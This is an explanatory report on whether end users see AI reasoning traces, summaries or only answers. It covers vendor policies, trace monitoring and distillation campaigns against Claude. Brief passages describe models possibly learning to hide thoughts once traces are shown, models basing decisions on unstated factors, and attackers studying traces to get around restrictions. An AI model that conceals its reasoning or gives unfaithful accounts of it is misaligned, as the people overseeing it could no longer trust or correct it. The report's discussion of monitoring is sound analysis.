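# What end users should be shown of an AI model's reasoning, and why

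## What is a model's reasoning, and how much of it can a user be shown?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. The full, unedited text is called the reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. It can include a plan, a calculation, or a mistake and its correction, and it is often several times longer than the answer. Companies differ in whether they show users the whole trace, a shorter account of it, or only the answer. Showing the whole trace is not as straightforwardly honest as it may seem, because the way the model produces it and the way developers train the model make it something other than a simple transcript of the model's thinking.

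### Tokens, traces and answers

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the response is complete.

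The model writes the trace the same way, between special markers, and then writes the answer. When it starts the answer, the whole trace is part of the text it is working from, so anything in the trace can affect the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In the guide's sample record of one request, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. At the usual rate of about 0.75 words per token, that is about 770 words of trace and 120 words of answer.

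On hard problems, a model uses the trace as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why from the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, a transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the stack allows, the model cannot finish it in one pass and has to write an intermediate result into the text, where the lower layers can pick it up on the next pass. But much computation also happens inside the layers, as numbers that never become words, so Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete representations of the reasoning. On an easy problem, the model may not need the trace.

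### What the training rewards

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, so their traces start out as more or less ordinary language. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out one such recipe in detail. The developers took questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and had the model write 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the trace and the answer inside their proper markers. The training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

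advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every part of the correct attempts more probable. If one of them includes a mistaken calculation that is later corrected, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the step that led to the right answer.

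This scoring does not depend on whether a person could follow the trace. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that training on this reward alone sets no upper limit on how far traces can move away from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of written examples does. The expected reward adds up the chances of a right answer over every possible trace, so a legible trace counts for no more than an illegible one that leads to the right answer equally often. The proof establishes what the reward permits, not how far any particular model drifts. It also leaves out the small penalty that DeepSeek-AI placed on departures from a reference copy of the model. That penalty restrained the model only loosely, since the developers replaced the reference copy with the newest version every 400 steps.

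The first DeepSeek model from this process, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers first trained its successor, R1, on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning, and later added a reward based on the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but they accepted that to make the traces more readable. So when a trace is readable, either the model has kept the habits it learned from human text or someone has worked to make it readable.

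This kind of training also leads models to reconsider their reasoning often. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails. In one trace printed by DeepSeek-AI, a model solving an equation with nested square roots stops, writes "Wait, wait" and starts over.

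### One problem, five displays

Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The trace below and the displays after it are illustrations, not the output of any actual model. A full-trace display would put all of this in front of the user:

> Need the largest number dividing 1071 and 462. Try factors. Digit sums are 9 and 12, so both divide by 3, leaving 357 and 154. 154 = 2 × 7 × 11. 357 = 3 × 119 and 119 is prime, so nothing else in common. Answer 3. Wait, 119 = 7 × 17, not prime. So there's a 7 in both. Do it by division, safer. 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. 462 = 3 × 147 + 21. 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. Last nonzero remainder 21. Agrees with 3 × 7. Answer 21.

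The second half uses Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the remainder, 147, so the algorithm can replace the larger number with the remainder and repeat with the smaller pair until the remainder is zero. The same work looks quite different in the other displays.

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | "Used Euclid's algorithm: divided 1071 by 462, then kept dividing each divisor by its remainder until the remainder was zero. The last divisor was 21." The answer follows. |
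| Progress updates | During the work: "Found a common factor of 3. Checking for others." Then: "Switching from factorising to repeated division." The answer follows. |
| Text opened on demand | "The greatest common divisor is 21." Beside it, a closed panel with the label "Show reasoning". |
| Answer only | "The greatest common divisor is 21." |

A reasoning summary is a shorter account of the trace, usually written by a second model. Here the summary leaves out the false start, including the slip about 119 and the moment the trace settled on 3. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, has a sample summary that uses the same two numbers. It consists of the name of the algorithm, three lines of division and the result. A reader cannot tell from such a summary whether the trace reached the answer directly or after a mistake.

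Progress updates come mainly from agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic describes an update as a note telling the person watching what the model has just found and what it will do next. In one of Anthropic's samples, an agent investigating a failing login test reports that the program never refreshes an expired token and names the file it is about to edit. The model may skip an update at any step. Updates differ from summaries in timing, and also in purpose, because the model writes them for a reader, whereas a summary condenses text that was not written for one.

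An interface that shows reasoning only when the user opens a panel could put either the trace or just the summary in that panel. A user who never opens it sees only the answer.

An answer-only display can still contain an explanation, because the answer may include one. In Anthropic's sample, the summary works through Euclid's algorithm, and the answer then does so again. The explanation in the answer is post-hoc, meaning that it is a justification written after the answer has been fixed. It can be clearer than the trace, but it may not follow the same steps.

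### What the user wants the text for

Somebody looking at a model's reasoning may want to check the answer, understand the method, redirect the model while it works, or contest a decision.

A user can check the answer 21 in two steps without the trace. The number 21 divides both 1071 and 462, since 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22. No larger number does, because 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, so any number that divides both must also divide 21. An answer that included these two steps would be easier to check than the full trace, which includes a wrong answer and its retraction. Most questions that people bring to a model have no such short proof. To check a diagnosis or the reading of a contract, the user has to weigh the steps of an argument, and the trace may then contain something useful that the summary lacks, just as the slip about 119 shows a careful reader where to look twice. But more text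 does not always help. The sample summary in OpenAI's guide for developers runs to more than seventy words before the answer that the capital of France is Paris, and none of them would help a user who doubted that answer.

A user who checks an AI's answers badly risks overreliance, which means accepting answers that are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, and points out that following an accurate system is not enough to make reliance appropriate. If a model gets 90 answers out of 100 right, a user who accepts all of them has still overrelied ten times. That user lacks calibrated trust, which is high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong. The term comes from Lee and See's work on automation, where it meant a match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness, as *To Trust or Distrust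 Trust Measures* (2024) recounts. Matching trust to each answer is more demanding. Trust and reliance are also different, although *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions.

A student who wants to understand the method and use it on other numbers is probably best off with the summary or a worked answer, because the trace mixes two methods and abandons one halfway. How the model arrived at 21 hardly matters for this student, since a correct account of Euclid's algorithm teaches the algorithm even if the model got its answer by factorising or had seen the problem before.

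To redirect the model, a user needs the text early enough to act on it. Suppose a teacher wants the problem solved by factorising because the class has not met Euclid's algorithm yet. The update about switching to repeated division lets the teacher step in, while a perfect summary at the end comes too late. This matters little on a problem that takes seconds, but an agent can spend hours going the wrong way. The product also has to accept corrections. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that lets users send new instructions while the model is still working. An update can help users redirect the model without giving reasons, provided it is right about what happens next.

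Contesting a decision is the most demanding use of the text. Suppose a school uses a reasoning model to mark homework, and the model takes two marks off a pupil who found 21 by factorising. The summary gives "working incomplete" as the reason. If the model actually took the marks off for spelling, even a thorough appeal against the stated reason will not address the real one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful or even correct. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind. The defendant has the most reason to contest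 the prediction, but is not the user and may never see the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that helps users check a model's answers but gives them no grounds for contesting one. It supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered to the model, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, yet the highlights never reflect anything the model did. Good results from users therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every readable explanation loses something. Researchers can test it only indirectly because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes,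 they cannot observe a model's decision process.

### Consumers, developers and auditors

Most people in these examples are consumers. They use a finished product, see one answer and have perhaps a minute to spend on it.

Developers build that product on somebody else's model. They reach the model through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another, and they decide how much of the response to pass on. Anthropic, for example, lets them request summaries, progress updates alone, or neither. What a consumer sees thus depends on decisions by both the model vendor and the developer. A developer trying to find out why a prompt fails on one request in fifty wants detail that wouldn't interest a customer. Developers also have to account for the cost of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for whether or not anyone sees the text.

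An auditor examines how a system behaves over many cases, whether for the vendor, a regulator or the public. To detect misbehaviour, auditors can read traces themselves or have another model read them and flag the suspicious ones. Both are forms of reasoning monitoring. A strange passage may mean little to a consumer who sees it once, but an auditor who finds it in 300 of 10,000 traces has something to investigate. Auditors can use traces that no consumer has seen, provided the vendor keeps them and grants access. Summaries would be a poor substitute, because the summarising model may have dropped the passages the auditor is looking for, such as the slip about 119.

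## What do the companies show now, and what reasons have they given?

OpenAI hid the reasoning trace of its first reasoning model in September 2024 and showed users a summary instead. In early 2025, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) let outsiders read raw traces, and Google did the same in one of its developer tools. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI give developers summaries at most, while two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, still provide the raw traces. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their reasons when they launched their first reasoning models. Google gave its reasons later, in replies to angry developers on a forum.

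### OpenAI hides the trace

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it explained why it hid the model's reasoning trace from users in two paragraphs headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". Most of the explanation concerns monitoring. If the trace is faithful and legible, the company can "read the mind" of the model and, for instance, look for signs that it is manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that this requires the model to be free to write its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. Without that training, the trace may contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want to show users directly. However, the same announcement describes teaching o1 the company's safety rules and how to reason about them, so OpenAI did shape the trace to some extent.

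OpenAI also named user experience and competitive advantage among the factors it had weighed, but did not elaborate on either. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

The company conceded that its decision had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer, and it showed users a model-written summary of the trace. The announcement also included o1-preview's chain of thought on several hard problems, as examples of what the product would withhold.

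Developers saw less of the reasoning than ChatGPT users did. Willison observed that on release day the programming interface returned no reasoning text, although OpenAI charged for the hidden tokens. ChatGPT users saw a series of short steps. When Ethan Mollick, who had early access, tested the model on a crossword, one step described a mismatch between the first letters of 1 Across and 1 Down and a possible replacement of "LIES" with "CONS". Willison, who builds software on language models, said that running a complex prompt without being able to see key details of how the model handled it felt like "a big step backwards".

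### DeepSeek shows everything

Four months later DeepSeek released R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a news item from early 2025, described R1 as a model that "bares all", whereas OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 hid their steps. Anyone could try R1 on DeepSeek's website. Developers received the reasoning trace in a separate field next to the answer, and DeepSeek told them in its documentation that they could "view, display, and distill it".

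DeepSeek justified showing the trace as openness. In its release notes, it put R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and said that customers could train other models on the outputs they received through the interface. OpenAI, by contrast, had listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the trace. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, and it reported that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek did not argue in the release notes that reading the trace helps an ordinary user judge an answer.

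On 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on Reddit that the company would soon show a much more detailed version of the reasoning, and credited R1 with changing its mind. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, added that showing the whole trace would lead competitors to distil the model, but that the most committed users wanted to see it and the company would look for a balance. In early February ChatGPT began to display fuller summaries for o3-mini, though still not the raw trace. OpenAI said that the model reviews the trace in an extra step, removing unsafe content and simplifying complicated ideas. This step also let people who do not speak English read the reasoning in their own language.

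### Anthropic shows the raw text, then summarises it

Anthropic took a third position in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode. It showed users the raw trace, with a long list of warnings. In the announcement, the company argued that watching the model think would make its answers easier to understand and check. It also cited its own safety research, in which contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer had helped researchers spot possible deception. It thought people would find the text interesting too, as some of its researchers with a background in mathematics or physics had recognised in it their own way of working through hard problems.

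Anthropic warned that the trace was colder than Claude's answers and included wrong or half-formed ideas, because the company had not applied its usual character training to it. More seriously, Anthropic did not know whether the trace represented what was going on in the model, and its early results suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention. It also warned that attackers might study the trace to find ways around Claude's restrictions and, more speculatively, that a model might start to hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that they would be shown. Anthropic called the display a research preview and promised to reconsider it for later models.

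Anthropic began summarising Claude's thinking in May 2025, when it released Claude 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the original, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells access to Claude. The change looked small at first. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, only about one trace in twenty was long enough to need summarising, and developers who wanted the raw text for advanced prompt work could ask the sales team for it.

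Anthropic has since narrowed what it shows. In its current documentation, it tells developers that the reasoning text they see is never the raw trace, and that no display setting will reveal it. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary by default. The first few lines of these summaries are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic recommends them as an aid to writing prompts. Starting with Opus 4.7, the interface returns an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary.

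Anthropic says it summarises the trace because summaries keep the full benefit of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but does not explain that phrase. It says it leaves the summary out, and the field empty, because the answer starts to appear sooner if the server does not have to send any reasoning text. Anthropic has also made it harder to get the trace by asking for it. On six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, a prompt that tries to make the model write its internal reasoning into the answer may lead to a refusal, which the interface labels "reasoning_extraction".

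People who use the Claude app see more by default than developers do. A timer shows how long the model has been thinking, and a section above the answer opens to show a summary of its reasoning. In the app's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, Anthropic recommends using this section to verify how Claude reached its conclusion. The summary sometimes stops early, with a notice that the rest is unavailable, when Anthropic's safety systems flag the reasoning as touching on information with an elevated risk of harm or misuse. The user can then try rephrasing the request.

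### The Gemini dispute

Google changed its display in the same month as Anthropic, and this time developers objected publicly and at length. Google AI Studio, a website where developers test prompts before building a product on Gemini, showed the raw thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro until May 2025, when Google replaced them with summaries. Google had already removed the raw thoughts from the programming interface some months earlier. In *Massive Regression* (2025), a thread on the company's forum for AI developers, dozens of people explained what they had used the traces for.

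Many developers had used the traces to find mistakes in their own prompts, because an answer can look good even when the model has misread the request. One had often noticed in the trace that the model "subtly misunderstood my requirements", or had failed to process a document but answered as if it had read it. Another used the trace to find wrong assumptions that the model had made because the prompt left out something crucial. The final output often gave no hint of these assumptions. A third poster in *Massive Regression* valued the trace because it included criticism of the user's work, whereas the answer tended to leave out the problems and offer praise.

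The loss was worse for developers writing system instructions, which a model is given in every conversation. With only a summary, they could no longer see how an instruction affected the reasoning. Others had relied on the traces to tune agents. One poster accepted that showing the full trace carried some danger but still called the change a significant downgrade for developers.

Besides debugging, people used the traces to learn and to brainstorm. One person learned programming by reading the trace while the model wrote code, and another compared the old display to a short tutorial in structured thinking with every query. Some found the thoughts more helpful than the answer for brainstorming. One poster would ask the model to list 200 candidates, rate them and pick the best ten, and could start reading the candidates within seconds. After the change, it could take five minutes for anything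 useful to appear. Even an accurate summary would not have met this need, because the poster wanted the intermediate material itself.

The summaries also annoyed people because they contained so little information. Posters mocked lines such as "I am completing this task". Several asked for a switch to let each user choose between the summary and the full text.

Google's fullest reply came from Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identified as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. He wrote in *Massive Regression* that the change was "purely cosmetic", correcting posters who believed that the summaries had made Gemini's answers worse. The model still reasoned with its full thoughts, he explained, and the system produced the summary afterward. Google was looking separately into reports that a version of the model from early May did worse on certain tasks. The summaries and that version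 reached users within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger in the thread was about the display.

Kilpatrick then defended the summaries for consumers. Google was building the Gemini app as a universal assistant, Kilpatrick said, and so few of its users "will or do read" the thoughts that the product was better without them. Kilpatrick gave no figure. Kilpatrick was more sympathetic to developers, saying that the value of raw thoughts was clear and that bringing them back to AI Studio was "something we can explore". Kilpatrick also described the summaries as an improvement for developers using the interface, whose programs had received no thoughts of any kind for months and could now at least collect summaries automatically and in bulk. In the long term, Kilpatrick could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems", because models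 would do more while reasoning, such as using tools, and people would need to observe it.

A colleague conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. A product manager for the Gemini interface then promised, also in *Massive Regression*, early notice of future changes and clear guidelines on how stable each version would be, and asked developers to help get the summaries to the right level of detail. The manager did not promise to restore the raw thoughts, and explained the decision only by saying that Google had weighed "a lot of pros and cons".

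None of the three replies mentions copying. An outsider, Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, gave that explanation to VentureBeat, saying that a competitor could use raw traces to train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Kambhampati also suggested that OpenAI may have first decided to hide its traces because it realised people would notice how incoherent they were. R1 had written 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, Kambhampati said, and most users could not understand such text. Kambhampati expected them to understand summaries better, and compared a summary to a lesson from a teacher who solves a problem after many false starts, then explains it in whatever way helps the students. Such a lesson may reveal little about how the teacher found the solution.

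In August 2026, fifteen months after the dispute, Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, still offered the summaries as the way to see what the model was doing. A June version of the guide advised developers to study the summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts, although the forum's users had found them too thin for those tasks.

### How a summary is made

The second model can start writing the summary before the trace is finished. At Anthropic, the summary can appear piece by piece while the reasoning continues.

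The reasoning model writes its answer from the full trace and never receives the summary, so the summary's quality doesn't affect the answer. It also means the model can't correct a summary that misrepresents it. Anthropic shortens progress updates in the same way, normally to a sentence or two.

OpenAI provides summaries of a model's reasoning only if the developer asks for them. Developers can choose between summarisers with different levels of detail, including "concise" and "detailed", although not every model supports all of them. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before using summarisers with the latest models.

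Summaries from different companies can differ greatly. xAI's developer guide, *Reasoning*, includes a sample summary about a projectile launched from a 45-metre cliff at 30 metres per second. The summary chooses a method (conservation of energy), writes out the equations, gets a speed of about 42.4 metres per second and confirms that the launch angle doesn't affect it. A reader could check all of this line by line. Gemini's summaries are more like a running commentary. *Anomalous Tokens on Gemini 3.0 Pro*, a user's account of a strange malfunction, reproduces one from a conversation in which the user asked how to install some software by hand and Gemini responded with text about tumours, which nobody had mentioned. The "Show thinking" section opened with the heading "Analyzing Tumor Characteristics" and a remark that the model was focusing on the tumours. That opening showed the user what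 the reasoning was about, but not how it had got there.

### How a hidden trace travels between turns

Hiding the trace creates a technical problem, because the model often needs its earlier reasoning again. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it first needs today's date and calls the developer's program to look it up. The program sends the date back in a new request. Unless the vendor has stored the conversation, that request must contain everything the model needs to continue, including its reasoning so far.

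DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its current guide for developers, shows this same example with readable reasoning. The model writes that it needs tomorrow's date before it can check the weather. The program receives that sentence and sends it back with the result. If the program leaves the reasoning out, DeepSeek's server rejects the request.

A vendor that wants to keep the trace secret encrypts it instead. Its server sends the developer's program the full trace as a long string of characters that the developer can't read, along with a summary or an empty field. The program returns the string unchanged with the next request, and the server decrypts it and puts the original trace back into the model's input. Anthropic calls the string a signature, and ignores anything a developer types into the empty field beside it. Google calls it a thought signature, and xAI sends one with every response from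 Grok 4.7 in the newer of its two interfaces. A vendor can also store the trace on its own servers. A developer who uses OpenAI this way sends only the identifier of the previous response, and the server finds the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit where an encrypted trace will work. OpenAI discards it if the developer moves to another family of models or to a less capable model, or if a different organisation or user sends it back. It calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Starting with GPT-6.2, it also discards the trace if an earlier part of the conversation has been edited. Anthropic runs a similar check on its recent models, and may reject the whole request if an earlier message or instruction has changed. It also limits which models can read each other's traces. Claude Fable 5.1 can read those of Opus 5.5, for instance, but not the other way round. A developer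 who switches models during a long task may therefore keep all the visible messages but lose the reasoning behind them.

### The position in late 2026

xAI moved from traces to summaries with less public explanation than Anthropic or Google. In April 2025 it released Grok 3 Mini, and Box, a company that offers the model to its own customers, listed accessible raw thinking traces among its features. By the time of Grok 4.3, according to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, developers received only a summary. In its own guide, updated in November 2026, xAI offers summaries for Grok 4.7 and gives no reason for withholding the rest. Musk had given one for the consumer app in February 2025, at the launch of Grok 3: the app obscured some of the model's thoughts so that rivals could not copy it.

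Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, treats reasoning as an ordinary part of the conversation. The company says its Kimi K3 model always reasons and keeps its earlier reasoning from one turn to the next. In its guide to reasoning effort, it requires developers to send back the model's complete message, including the reasoning text.

A company's app may show something different from what its documents for developers describe. The Claude app, for example, offers every user a summary of the model's reasoning, while the developer interface leaves that summary blank by default. The dates in the app column show when a company or a user last described the display, so an entry from 2024 or 2025 may be out of date.

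| Company | Consumer app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: summary (September 2024), fuller for o3-mini (February 2025) | No trace. Summary if the developer asks for it |
| Anthropic | Claude: summary in a section that the user opens (December 2026) | No trace. On recent models, no reasoning text unless the developer asks for summaries or progress updates |
| Google | Gemini: summary (May 2025) | No trace. Summary if the developer asks for it |
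| xAI | Grok: reasoning with some parts obscured (February 2025) | No trace. Summary for Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek: full trace (January 2025) | Full trace by default |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi: unconfirmed | Reasoning text, which the developer must send back unchanged |

The table covers models that the companies run on their own servers. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, so whoever runs one has the raw trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks hosts to return the trace to developers unless a request excludes it, because the text may be useful for research into how models work. But it says end users should not see the raw trace, and provides a separate field for a summary to show them instead. Protecting a competitive advantage can hardly be the reason for this restriction, since any rival can download the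 model and collect as many traces as it likes.

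## Does hiding the reasoning stop rivals from copying the model?

Hiding a model's reasoning trace makes the model harder to copy but does not prevent copying. A rival loses text that would have helped train its own model, but still receives all of the answers, code and tool calls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported copying campaigns in February 2026, although none of them was giving customers the raw traces of its newest models.

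### How one model learns from another

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They assemble prompts that cover the skills they want, perhaps several hundred thousand, and save the teacher's response to each. Usually they then discard bad examples, such as solutions with a wrong final answer, and train the student to predict the remaining responses one token at a time.

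For each example, the training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the teacher's output, and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the teacher's text up to that point. The sum runs over all the tokens. A token to which the student gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one to which it gave 1% adds about 4.6, so training changes the student most where it would have written something else. A company that distils its own model can also have the student match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but an outsider normally gets only the text.

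That text can be the answer alone, or the trace followed by the answer. *Beyond the Answer*, a 2026 paper on constructing traces to suit a particular student, treats answer-only training as the special case in which the trace is empty. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a student trained on the answer alone can reduce the loss by learning to write "21" after the question, which is little use with other numbers. With the trace, it must also predict the 147 that follows "1071 = 2 × 462 +". That takes one multiplication and one subtraction, and the same kind of step appears in every problem that Euclid's algorithm solves. The trace also gives the student practice in catching mistakes, such as the slip about 119.

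A trace is also longer than the answer. In OpenAI's sample record of one request, hiding the reasoning would keep 86% of the text from a rival.

### What students gain from traces

DeepSeek published the best-known evidence in January 2025, in its paper on R1. It made two reasoning models from Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one on about 800,000 examples collected while building R1, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems with full traces. It trained the other with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1.

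| Test | Trained on R1's examples | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Training a small model on a strong model's solutions worked better than having the small model discover its own, and it took much less computing power. A vendor with a better model therefore has reason to fear copying. However, the small model was trained on reasoning traces and answers together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

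*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compares student models trained with and without a stronger model's written reasoning. The students learned to carry out tasks on websites from records of the stronger model's actions and reasoning, which came in blocks averaging 1,011 characters. A student trained on the complete records succeeded on 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a standard test. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the actions, the success rate fell to 33.6%, about four-fifths of the full score. Cutting each block off after 500 or 250 characters also gave worse results than keeping it whole. The researchers suspect that students then learn to stop in mid-thought, which may be worse than learning to act with no written reasoning.

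In the same experiments, the researchers also let the teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, think for longer. Its visible reasoning did not get any longer, and a student trained on the new records succeeded only 24.4% of the time, well below the 33.6% for the student that saw no reasoning at all. The researchers hypothesise that the teacher deliberated more internally and put a more summarised version into the text the student could see. That would support the vendors' hope that a student learns less from a summary than from a trace. But thin reasoning can hardly be the whole explanation, because the student did worse than the one that saw none. The teacher may also have acted differently on the websites.

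Traces also have limits as training material. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes training small models to summarise court opinions, some of them on a teacher model's reasoning without the finished summaries. When asked for a summary, these models often kept reasoning instead, and the researchers had to change the training to prevent this. A rival who obtained only traces would still need the answers.

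### Who collected Claude's outputs, and what they wanted

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once.

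MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and it wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and coordinating agents. Hiding the trace does little to protect that skill, because customers must still receive the code they pay for. When an agent searches a folder or runs a test, it sends the instruction to the customer's own software, which carries it out and can record it. MiniMax evidently valued this material, because when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

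DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at about 1% of the total, and the most focused on reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the student model generates its own traces and doesn't need Claude's. DeepSeek also collected reworded versions of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks were meant to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored topics. Moonshot AI targeted a broad range of skills, including coding, data analysis and computer vision, and sought Claude's reasoning traces only in a later phase.

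By September, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba had run a campaign more than nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined. It targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mainly on software and long agent tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used what it collected to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

| Company | What it sought from Claude | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
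|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, grading, rewording of sensitive questions | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | Agents, tool use, coding, vision; later, reasoning | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Coding, tool use, coordination of agents | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Reasoning on coding and agent tasks | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
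| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Reasoning, grading, cleaning of training data | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Training data based on its own users' sessions | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice.

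Some of the newer campaigns collected real users' exchanges with Claude, so they did not look like mass querying. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Those customers believed they were using Kimi or DeepSeek, and some had entered live passwords or police records. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts that outside vendors had logged while people used Claude through intermediaries.

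All these numbers come from Anthropic, which says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. The counts measure how hard the rivals tried, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples to train its student models in 2025. MiniMax collected at least sixteen times as many exchanges, but a raw exchange is less useful than a checked example with a full trace. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign adds to a model.

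### Other reports, denials and the US government

OpenAI and Google made their reports on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's first one. OpenAI told a US House committee in writing that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically and had hidden where their requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News.

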